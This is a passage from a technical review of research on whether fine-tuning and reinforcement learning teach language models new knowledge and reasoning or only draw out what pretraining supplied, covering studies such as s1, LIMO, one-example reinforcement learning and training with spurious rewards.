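| How the model got the news | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Multi-hop-tuned, direct | Multi-hop-tuned, two-step |
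|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after fine-tuning mostly measure memory, because the models had trained on those questions. The two-step scores are more informative because the models hadn't seen those questions before. Fine-tuning on the news raised the two-step scores by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the multi-hop-tuned one, so both models could learn a fact after pretraining and use it to answer a new question. This contradicts the claim that knowledge comes *entirely* from pretraining, but it is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

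Raghavendra and colleagues also concluded that training a model to reason makes it better at absorbing new knowledge. The gains of 25 and 28 points give little support for this, since a three-point difference on 100 questions could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger from the tests that put the news in the prompt, where the base model gained 22 points and the multi-hop-tuned model gained 44. Multi-hop training seems to have improved the model's use of facts in the prompt more than its ability to store new ones.

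In the first row, the multi-hop-tuned model answered 32 direct questions correctly before it was given the news, so some of the answers must have been guessable. "Flowers" came out in January 2023 and was an immediate hit, so a model with data up to March had a good chance of naming Miley Cyrus. The way the news was presented also mattered. When the researchers continued pretraining on the text of the events, the base model got only 16 two-step questions right, compared with 37 after training on questions and answers.

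### The cost of teaching new facts

Facts100 shows that fine-tuning can add facts, but not how readily it does so or what happens to the facts a model already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied both with a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and a large set of simple questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To determine what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples.

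They classed a fact as Unknown if none of the model's answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They divided the rest by how often the model's most probable answer was correct: always (HighlyKnown), sometimes (MaybeKnown) or never (WeaklyKnown). They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets with different proportions of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions about facts not in the training data.

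The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had fitted most of the Known examples and only a few of the Unknown. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples did no harm, and removing them made almost no difference. With longer training the model learned them too, and began to get questions wrong that it could have answered before. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear equation:

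Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of Known examples the model has fitted, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained only on Unknown facts for 50 passes, and accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. Training on Unknown facts about one kind of relation also hurt answers about other kinds.

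Gekhman and colleagues agree with part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. They accept that most factual knowledge comes from pretraining, because their model learned new facts so poorly during fine-tuning. But they think fine-tuning teaches more than style. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts scored 40.5% on the full test, and one trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 43.6%, although the questions had the same format. The choice of facts affected how well the model used its knowledge from pretraining. The difference is small, and a supporter of the hypothesis could call it elicitation, but "format" doesn't describe it well.

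The harm is partly avoidable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models from the Qwen and Llama families. In their main example, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. It learned to answer 94.6% of the unknown ones, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell about 15 points from its peak. They then penalized the model for moving too far from the output probabilities of a copy trained only on known facts. The drop shrank to about two points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

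Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the cause, and their results suggest that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught models invented facts about names that resembled real ones and about random strings of characters. Facts about the lifelike names caused more damage as their number grew, while facts about the random strings caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. Another theory was that a model trained to state things it doesn't know picks up a general habit of making things up, but that habit should have appeared with both kinds of facts.

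The knowledge claim still holds up reasonably well as a description of where a model's facts come from, since 8,000 facts are very few compared with what pretraining provides. It is weaker as a claim about what fine-tuning can do. In 2024, the slow learning and the damage to existing knowledge suggested that fine-tuning was the wrong way to add facts. By 2026, the damage, at least, seemed to be due more to the fine-tuning method used than to fine-tuning itself.

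### Reinforcement learning and recall

Reinforcement learning has less opportunity to add facts, because the model trains only on its own answers, but it can still improve factual scores considerably. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to factual questions and told them to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. They removed every test question about the same fact as a training question. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1's score on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, whereas SFT on the same data resulted in a score of 29.5%.

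Yang and colleagues attribute this to better recall. They sampled 128 answers to each question before training, and the more often the correct answer appeared, the more likely the trained model was to give it as its first choice. When they allowed up to 256 attempts per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which the models scored around 5% or less before training, reinforcement learning made no meaningful difference.

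However, the trained models correctly answered between 6% and 13% of the Natural Questions items for which none of the 128 earlier samples had been correct. Yang and colleagues think the models had stored these facts but almost never produced them. Some of the correct answers could also be better guesses, as when a model learns to favour the most famous name that fits a question, so a correct answer doesn't by itself show that the model had stored the fact.

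Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed a stricter test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts so rare that the question's subject and its answer never occurred together in a large body of text. They tested it on facts that were common in such text but that the model had failed to produce in three attempts. The training and test questions also concerned different kinds of relation. Reinforcement learning raised the test score from zero to 10.1%, while SFT on the same facts raised it to only 0.96%. The low SFT score suggests that few of the gains came from questions the model had missed by bad luck.

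Prompts can recover many of the same facts. In a test on medical codes, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1's reasoning training, by 23.7 points. When they prompted both models to work through the hierarchy of codes before answering, the gap shrank to 7.5 points. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which covers 13 models, reports that reasoning before answering recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a model has encoded but can't state directly.

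Some of the apparent improvement in recall is still a matter of format. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on trivia questions. Under strict scoring, which accepted only the exact answer and nothing else, its score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. When another model first extracted the answer from the response, the score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Well over half of the gain under strict scoring therefore seems to have come from learning to write the answer in the expected form. The remaining ten points are a real improvement, compared with less than four from SFT on the model's own correct reasoning.

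These studies support the knowledge claim, but they do not test every way reinforcement learning might add a fact. A model could guess an answer it did not know, receive a reward and remember it. The researchers wanted to measure recall, so they deliberately excluded this possibility by testing on different facts from the ones in training.

### Corrupted examples before reinforcement learning

Reasoning models often go through SFT on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. If SFT mainly teaches form, it shouldn't matter much whether those solutions are correct. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tested this with OLMo-2-1B, a small open base model, and GSM8K.

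They sorted the model's own mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and carried the wrong number through to the end. The researchers varied the type of mistake, whether it came in the first or last equation, and the proportion of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one uncorrupted set for comparison, this gave 361 training sets.

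After SFT on each set, they applied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They ran GRPO on the original GSM8K problems with the correct answers. Their main measure was pass@2, the share of problems for which at least one of two sampled answers is correct.

The model trained with SFT on uncorrupted solutions scored 43.6%, while those trained on fully corrupted ones averaged 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, both scored about 60%. Of the models trained on the 360 corrupted sets, the worst finished only 1.8 points below the one trained on uncorrupted solutions. Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' scores before and after reinforcement learning, but this adds little because nearly all the final scores were about the same.

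The corrupted solutions kept the original wording, so they still conveyed some of the method as well as the form. A solution with a wrong number in it might still say to find the total length of the rolls first and then add the baguettes. The low score after SFT also doesn't necessarily mean that the models reasoned badly. The largest drop came from sets in which the reasoning was correct and only the final answer was wrong, and a model can learn from these to solve a problem properly and then write down a wrong answer.

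In a second experiment, Misra and colleagues removed the useful wording and fine-tuned the model on as few as eight three-line examples, each with a question, one line of reasoning and an answer. In some versions the arithmetic was also nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 69.3% after SFT on eight nonsense sums, 60.7% after SFT on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no SFT. The researchers suggest that training on thousands of detailed solutions ties the model to one way of solving problems and leaves it less room to explore during reinforcement learning.

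Training on eight correct sums led to a score of only 60.9%, and there is no obvious reason why false sums should teach a model more than correct ones. Scores may differ by several points from one run to another. If so, the advantage of sums over full solutions is less certain than it looks, although most of the other sets of sums also beat full solutions. The gap between any SFT and none is much larger, partly because the scoring rule accepts an answer only after a particular marker, so a model that never learned the marker would fail however well it reasoned.

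Misra and colleagues describe the result as a division of labour in which SFT teaches form and reinforcement learning discovers the reasoning. The evidence that SFT teaches form is good, at least for one small model on one set of easy problems. The claim that reinforcement learning discovers the reasoning is harder to justify. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning without any SFT solved 80.1%, and none of the other starting points they compared beat it by as much as ten points. The eight sums mostly improved the chance of success in the first few tries.

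## Small reasoning datasets and the hypothesis restated in 2025

In early 2025 two research groups tried LIMA's method on competition mathematics. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 problems with long worked solutions, and both reported a gain of at least 30 points on a hard exam. The two papers, s1 and LIMO, each share an author with LIMA (Luke Zettlemoyer and Pengfei Liu, respectively). Both groups argued that the model could already reason after pretraining and that the examples only activated the ability.

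### s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce the behaviour of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that does better the longer it works on a problem. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them from one collection of mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking then wrote an answer and a reasoning trace (a chain of thought for the new model to imitate) for each question. The researchers removed badly formatted questions and any that either the 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct could solve. They chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496, drawing from 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long traces.

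Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The team also found a way to make the model reason for longer. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaces the marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then counts again after "Wait" is added and finds three.

The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American exam for strong high-school students. The untuned model solved 26.7% of them, the fine-tuned model 50.0%, and the fine-tuned model with "Wait" 56.7%. Training therefore accounts for about 23 of the 30 percentage points gained, and "Wait" for the other seven, a difference of two problems.

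When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples instead, the model scored 53.3%, one problem better than with the selected 1,000. They concluded that the extra data gave no substantial gain and noted that LIMA had found something similar. But the test had only 30 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the larger set could still have a considerable advantage. The full set also contained the easy and badly formatted questions that the team had filtered out of the smaller one, so the comparison is a poor test of quantity alone.

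The choice of examples mattered more than it had for chat. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%, and 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as without the training. Zhao and colleagues had trained a good chat assistant on just the longest responses in a dataset, but in s1, training on the longest traces gave worse results overall than training on the mixed selection.

The correctness of the examples seems to have mattered less. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the answers in the final set. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. This agrees with what Misra and colleagues later found with corrupted solutions, and suggests that the model was not learning much mathematics from the traces.

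### The effect of "Wait"

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined how much a single added word helps a model solve problems. If the word lets a model solve problems it had just failed, with no further training, that is good evidence that the ability was already there. Muennighoff and colleagues had published a curve showing that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning. Wu found that most of this curve comes from cutting the reasoning short, which forces the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. The same curve appeared in models without s1's training, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself.

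Adding "Wait" had little effect on most problems. s1's accuracy stayed fairly steady for the first four additions, then fluctuated because the model kept changing its answer to one problem. Wu also tried adding the word with r1-distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. The model gave the same answer as before 98.9% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. Unless someone who knows the right answer can say when to stop, adding another "Wait" may just as easily make a correct solution wrong as fix an incorrect one.

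The seven points that s1 gained from "Wait" could also be chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several reasoning models and reported margins of error of about three to eight points on AIME 2024, compared with about one point or less on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The 23 points that s1 gained from training are well above that range. Wu's criticism doesn't apply to them either, because it concerns the effect of longer reasoning rather than how the model came to reason well.

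### LIMO

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim about small datasets. The February version used 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500. In July they released a new dataset of 800 examples and a new model, which scored 63.3% and 95.6% on the same benchmarks. Both versions started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| | s1 | LIMO, February | LIMO, July |
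|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 817 | 800 |
| AIME 2024, before | 26.7% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| AIME 2024, after | 56.7% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MATH500, before | 84.0% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| MATH500, after | 93.0% | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The "before" scores on AIME differ by ten points although the model is the same, and Wu measured that model at 13.3%. Muennighoff and colleagues took the model's most probable answer to each problem, Ye and colleagues averaged over four sampled answers, and Wu used a different prompt. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue for this reason that a score reflects the whole procedure, including the prompt and the length limit, not just the model. LIMO's larger gain therefore doesn't show that its examples were better than s1's.

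A model's pretraining data may also have included old exam problems. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, reports that the February model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025. That exam was held the same month, so the starting model can't have been trained on it. The score is lower than on the 2024 exam, but far too high for memorization to explain most of LIMO's success.

To build the July dataset, Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts, and had r1-distill try each of the rest 32 times. They kept the 2,125 problems that it solved between one and three times. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and r1-distill, wrote solutions to these. The researchers scored each solution on its length (30% of the score) and its use of checking words such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such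 as "perhaps" (25%), and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). The 800 problems with the highest-scoring solutions became the training set.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on two much larger datasets. The model scored 50.2% on AIME 2024 after training on 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces covering mathematics, code, science and puzzles. It scored only 6.5%, ten points below the untuned model, after training on 100,000 mathematics problems with conventional step-by-step solutions. Training on many short solutions evidently taught the model to answer in a way that worked badly on hard problems.

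### From format to latent reasoning

Ye and colleagues presented their hypothesis as an extension of LIMA's idea to reasoning, but it omits LIMA's word "format". They propose that where pretraining has "comprehensively encoded" the knowledge of a field, a few well-designed demonstrations are enough for sophisticated reasoning to emerge. The demonstrations act as "cognitive templates" that show the model how to use what it knows over a long chain of thought. The February version of the paper extended this to reinforcement learning, describing it as one way to search for the reasoning traces that activate the model's ability. On this view, R1's training used trial and error to find the kind of traces that the LIMO team had selected by hand.

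Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesized that the trillions of tokens used in pretraining contain a great deal of reasoning, so the ability to reason is "already present" in the model and fine-tuning "just activates it". They called this similar to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The results are very different from those of the chat era. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses and found no improvement on benchmarks. In 2025, training on about 1,000 traces from a reasoning model was enough to at least double a benchmark score. The most likely reason is that the new examples taught the model to write out its calculations at length. Ye and colleagues also give this explanation and call the long chain of thought a workspace.

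LIMO and s1 don't settle the older question of what counts as format, because a long chain of thought with frequent checks can be considered either a format or a skill.

### Testing LIMO's two conditions

The LIMO hypothesis requires that the model have the necessary knowledge from pretraining and that the example traces be good. These conditions make it more qualified than LIMA's general claim, but also harder to refute. If a model still fails after training on 800 examples, a defender can say that it lacked the knowledge or that the traces weren't good enough. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires measuring both conditions before training and predicting the result from them.

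Ye and colleagues came fairly close to this for the traces. They took 500 problems with several correct solutions each, used their formula to sort the solutions into five levels, and trained a model on each level. Accuracy fell with each lower level. The formula doesn't depend on the trained model's performance, so the experiment could have found the opposite.

The formula gives higher scores to traces that are longer and use certain words, so a "good" trace is largely one that sounds like a reasoning model. Models trained on the lowest level wrote about 230 tokens per answer on average, and those trained on the highest wrote about 5,300. Length may account for much of the difference between the top and bottom levels, as it may have for LIMA's filtered examples. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO's data with a lower-quality set on smaller models. LIMO's advantage was smaller with an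 8-billion-parameter Llama model than with 3-billion-parameter ones, and the paper concludes that good data matters less as models become more capable.

To test the role of knowledge, Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size and architecture, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024, against 63.3% for the Qwen2.5 model. This confirmed a prediction they could make in advance, because they knew that Qwen2.5's pretraining had included better mathematics and code. But the two models had also been through different post-training, and nobody measured how much knowledge either one had. Better pretraining data could have supplied the habit of reasoning as well as facts and theorems. If "knowledge" includes that habit, the condition comes close to the claim that a model will reason well after training if it could reason well before.

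The experiment on model size has the same difficulty. After training on the 800 examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 68.3%. The small model may have retained less mathematics from pretraining, or it may have retained enough but been unable to sustain a long chain of reasoning. The hypothesis fits either explanation unless someone tests the small model's knowledge separately. Ye and colleagues list the minimum amount of pretrained knowledge as a subject for future research.

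Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning in at least two ways. They can count how often a model solves a problem before any tuning, or they can use a model whose pretraining text they can inspect. Both methods became common in the debate over reinforcement learning.

### Teachers and starting models

The small number of examples understates the work that went into them. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and r1-distill learned from 800,000 examples. LIMO used both models to write solutions, and used r1-distill to decide which problems were hard enough. A developer without an existing reasoning model couldn't have used this method. LIMO's examples could also be much longer, up to 16,000 tokens, whereas LIMA's in 2023 averaged about 750.

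This doesn't refute the claim that the ability was latent, since another model's examples can elicit a latent ability. But the student may instead have learned new methods from its teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that s1 nearly matched Gemini on AIME 2024, with 56.7% against 60.0%, and take this as a sign that their distillation worked. That result is consistent with both explanations. When the team replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's, they got a better model, so the choice of teacher matters. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) argues that a stronger model's traces can add new elements of reasoning, while reinforcement learning alone does not.

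The other objection is that LIMO and s1 began with an Instruct model, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, whereas LIMA began with a base model. Lambert puts the usual amount of instruction tuning in the industry at about a million prompts. Some of what the 1,000 traces activated could therefore have come from earlier post-training rather than pretraining. The experiments are good evidence that the ability was already present in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but they can't separate these two sources.

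*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) started with a base model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It compared training on 600 or 800 LIMO examples with training on about 8,000 others, and tested how well the models recovered when they had to continue from misleading reasoning. The models trained on less data weren't always worse, but their recovery rates differed greatly between versions saved at different points in training, even though those versions had similar benchmark scores. The models trained on 8,000 examples hardly varied. A small dataset may therefore be enough for a good benchmark score but not for consistent behaviour.

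### Larger datasets

Larger collections of traces produced higher scores. Muennighoff and colleagues list r1-distill, trained on 800,000 examples, at 72.6% on AIME 2024, and call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could do as well. Without any added "Wait", s1 covered about half the distance between the untuned model and r1-distill with one eight-hundredth of the examples. That is impressive if the aim is a competent model at low cost, but leaves a gap of more than 20 points.

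LIMO's results also plateau less than the paper suggests. The July model scored 57.5% on AIME 2024 when trained on the best 400 traces, 63.3% with 800, and 69.6% with 2,000. Ye and colleagues describe diminishing returns beyond 800 traces, but doubling the data from 400 to 800 added 5.8 points, and increasing it 2.5 times from there added another 6.3, even though the added traces ranked lower in quality. Scores on MATH500 did level off, but at about 95% they had little room to rise.

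Li and colleagues disputed "less is more". They had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions across many subjects, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 500,000 of its responses. Scores on science and mathematics benchmarks kept rising with the size of the set, even with randomly chosen examples. Training on difficult questions that called for varied strategies was more efficient, which supports LIMO and s1 on the value of selection. The larger sets also meant much more training, since ten passes through 1,000 examples is 10,000 example presentations, while eight passes through 500,000 is four million. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of new examples from that of longer training.

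Other researchers found the same trend. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), scores in mathematics, code and science kept improving as the number of training examples grew from 31,600 to ten times that number. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to carry out software tasks. The model fixed 26.3% of the real programming bugs in a benchmark after training on 31,600 examples and 39.7% after 100,000, with no sign of levelling off.

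Most of these experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, about a quarter the size of the models used in LIMO and s1. A supporter of the LIMO hypothesis can answer that smaller models have less latent ability to activate and so need more teaching. That's plausible, given how badly LIMO's examples worked on the 3-billion-parameter model. But a supporter who argues this also concedes that fine-tuning can teach a model to reason when pretraining hasn't done enough.

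*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that training on more than 1,000 examples still improved results, but adding more examples of the same kind eventually stopped helping on the hardest problems. Ye and colleagues had written that the difficulty of a task does not determine how much training it takes to elicit reasoning. Either that is wrong for the hardest problems or the models lacked the knowledge to solve them, and scores alone are not enough to tell which.

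### Lambert's case for elicitation

In an Interconnects essay on elicitation from the same months, Nathan Lambert compares post-training to Formula 1, where a team begins the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains a lot of speed by improving everything around them. His group raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged.

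Lambert, who rejects the word "superficial", also thinks casual readers took the wrong lesson from LIMA. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and its results on chat benchmarks, but that the improvements often don't carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone. Training has much deeper effects with different data. For example, a base model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics learns to write out a long chain of thought, and then does better on many other reasoning tests. Lambert has the same objection to LIMO. He is less critical of s1 because he reads it as a paper about a method for longer reasoning, not an argument that small datasets are enough.

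Lambert also considers the evidence against elicitation. Models trained on one open mathematics dataset had kept improving up to 14.3 million examples, which looks more like teaching than drawing out existing knowledge. He replies that most of the gain came early. He agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is hard to know when a skill is new and "often safer to assume" that it appeared in the pretraining data. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but as a theory it has the same weakness as LIMO's conditions, because someone who always makes that assumption will never find a counterexample.

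His strongest claim is that the success of reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems, compared with supervised training on millions, is the "ultimate endorsement" of the elicitation view. If so few problems are enough, the model must already have had most of the ability. Later in 2025, reports of large gains from reinforcement learning on a single example seemed to strengthen the argument.

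But the number of problems understates the amount of training. The model attempts each problem many times and learns from every attempt, and Muennighoff and colleagues say that R1's reinforcement learning involved millions of samples. LIMO and s1 also weaken the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Their models had no reinforcement learning after training on the new examples, yet LIMO did far better than the same model trained on 100,000 conventional solutions. The advantage that Lambert attributes to reinforcement learning may come largely from long chains of thought, however a model acquires them. That would still be compatible with elicitation, but it would make reinforcement learning less important to the argument.

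A further problem is that Lambert's definition of post-training includes the last stretch of training on high-quality web text, which many developers call mid-training. The model is still learning to predict text at that stage, as in pretraining, and can presumably pick up new knowledge in the same way. If this stage counts as post-training, post-training does more than extract knowledge the model gained in pretraining.

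By the spring of 2025, people on several sides had connected the two debates in print. Muennighoff and colleagues compared their result to LIMA's hypothesis, Ye and colleagues presented theirs as an extension of it, and Lambert applied it to reinforcement learning. While writing his essay, Lambert had corresponded with Mohit Raghavendra, the first author of the 2024 critique. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later named both men as critics of the hypothesis. Lambert does object to the word "superficial", but he accepts much of the rest. Misra and colleagues also relate their results to the hypothesis. They expect larger base models to need even fewer examples than their small one before reinforcement learning can begin to work, but they haven't tested this.

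## Reinforcement learning with one example or an uninformative reward

The small training sets behind s1 and LIMO still contained a great deal of mathematics, all of it written by stronger models. In 2025 researchers tried training with far less information. One team trained a model by reinforcement learning on a single problem, and another rewarded a model's answers at random. Both reported gains of more than 20 points on MATH500. The strictest form of the small-data argument is that such training supplies almost nothing, so the improvement must come from abilities the model already had. This argument depends on whether the training really supplies so little.

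### One training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. Their main example asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, given that the pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the speed. The last step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. The model could often solve the problem before training. It answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in another 6.3%.

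The researchers filled each training batch with 128 copies of the problem, had the model write eight responses to each copy, and trained for up to 2,000 steps. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a geometry problem in the same way gave 73.6%, the same score the model reached after training on 1,209 problems that included both examples. To find good examples, Wang and colleagues had first trained on the whole set and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on them varied. But most of the other problems they tried also raised the score by around 30 points.

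Accuracy on the training problem neared 100% within 100 steps, while test scores kept rising slowly for more than a thousand steps. By step 1,860, the model was answering the training problem with multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. It still wrote normal solutions to the test problems and got 74% of them right.

Training on one example did not always match training on the full set. The sail problem raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the extra mathematical training, from 3.2% to 43.6%, and the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 57.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only five points from the one problem and even less from the full set.

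### Format and other controls

To see how much of the gain was due to format, Wang and colleagues rewarded every response whose final answer the checking program could read, whether it was right or wrong. Training on the sail problem with this reward raised the model's MATH500 score to 65.4%, so about 80% of the improvement on that benchmark required no information about correctness. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the share was about two thirds.

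"Format" includes finishing a response as well as putting the answer in the right place. When another model checked for a correct answer anywhere in the response, the base model's score stayed at about 36%, so it lost few marks by putting right answers in the wrong place. But about 40% of its responses on MATH500 ended in repetition, which could keep it from reaching an answer, and a reward for readable answers presumably trains it to finish.

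The remaining 7.4 points depended on the example. When the researchers reduced the sail problem to its last step, the cube root, the model scored 65.4%, no better than with the format reward. Changing the answer from 12.8 to the more accurate 12.7 made little difference, but changing it to 4, which the model could learn to give, lowered the score to 57.0%. In another control, they dropped the reward and trained the model only to make its output more varied, which raised the score to 63.4% in twenty steps.

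They also put the sail problem in the prompt as a worked example, with a solution the model had written itself. This raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem. One easy problem in a prompt is unlikely to teach a model that much mathematics, so the model probably had most of the ability already.

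### One problem for many subjects

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method beyond mathematics. The team, which includes LIMO co-author Pengfei Liu, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model on a single problem per run and tested it on subjects from physics to computer science. Training on one prealgebra problem raised the average score from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 19.5% after training on the roughly 8,000 problems of the MATH dataset and 25.0% after training on a selection of 1,389 of them.

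Much of this gain again came from better formatting. The base model scored 3.3% in computer science, where many questions are multiple-choice and guessing among ten options would earn about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Putting the prealgebra problem in the prompt as a worked example raised the computer science score to 35.0%, and training on it raised the score to 49.5%. Averaged over all subjects, training beat the prompt by about ten points, so formatting does not explain the whole gain.

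Li, Huang and colleagues got even better results from synthetic problems that combine several sciences. In the main one, the model must calculate how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. They rewarded the answer two, which several strong models had agreed on. But by the problem's own figures, breaking the bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply about 598.5, so the answer should be three. As with the sail, the example's value can't have come from the accuracy of its answer.

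### Counting the graded attempts

Like the few thousand problems that Lambert cited, "one example" understates the amount of training. In the sail experiment, the model wrote 128 × 8 = 1,024 attempts per step for 2,000 steps, and a program graded all 2,048,000. The shorter run in *One Sample to Rule Them All* had 140 steps of 128 × 16 attempts, or 286,720 in total. If the attempts at the sail problem averaged 500 tokens, the model trained on about a billion tokens of its own writing, more than 1,300 times the length of LIMA's training set. Wang and colleagues note that using one example doesn't save computation and may require more.

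The program computes all two million grades from the same stored answer, so they don't supply two million separate facts. But the model can use them to try things out and keep what works. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, and a program that starts with only those rules, unable to play well, can become very strong by playing millions of games against itself. Because a long computation can build an ability from a short description, a small training set doesn't prove that the ability was present from the start.

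In the sail experiment, though, most of the improvement came too early for this to be a good explanation. The MATH500 score had reached 69.8% by step 60, so about nine tenths of the eventual gain came in the first 61,440 attempts, or 3% of the run. The model also learned less from later attempts, because in GRPO a group's rewards provide no training signal when all eight attempts get the same grade. Once the model is right 99% of the time, only about ten of the 128 groups in a step contain a mistake. The early jump looks like elicitation, and although the slow rise afterwards could be something else, it added only a few points.

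### Random and incorrect rewards

Random rewards avoid the problem of counting attempts, because grades unrelated to whether a model's answers are right can't help it select better mathematics, however many there are. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. The team included Luke Zettlemoyer, who also co-wrote LIMA, and Nathan Lambert.

The experiments in *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 64 problems and 16 responses per problem, for a total of 307,200 graded responses. In one run, every response had a 50% chance of a reward. Another run used only problems that the model usually got wrong, and rewarded responses that gave its most common wrong answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

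| Reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Readable format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding incorrect answers still reinforced mostly sound reasoning, because many of those answers were close to the right ones. This explanation doesn't work for the random rewards.

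The effect largely disappeared outside the Qwen family. OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and random or incorrect rewards usually left Llama models' scores flat or lower. Training on the sail problem also often failed to help these models. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards worked clearly better on AIME 2025, an exam written after the model's training data cutoff. The other rewards changed its score on that exam by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

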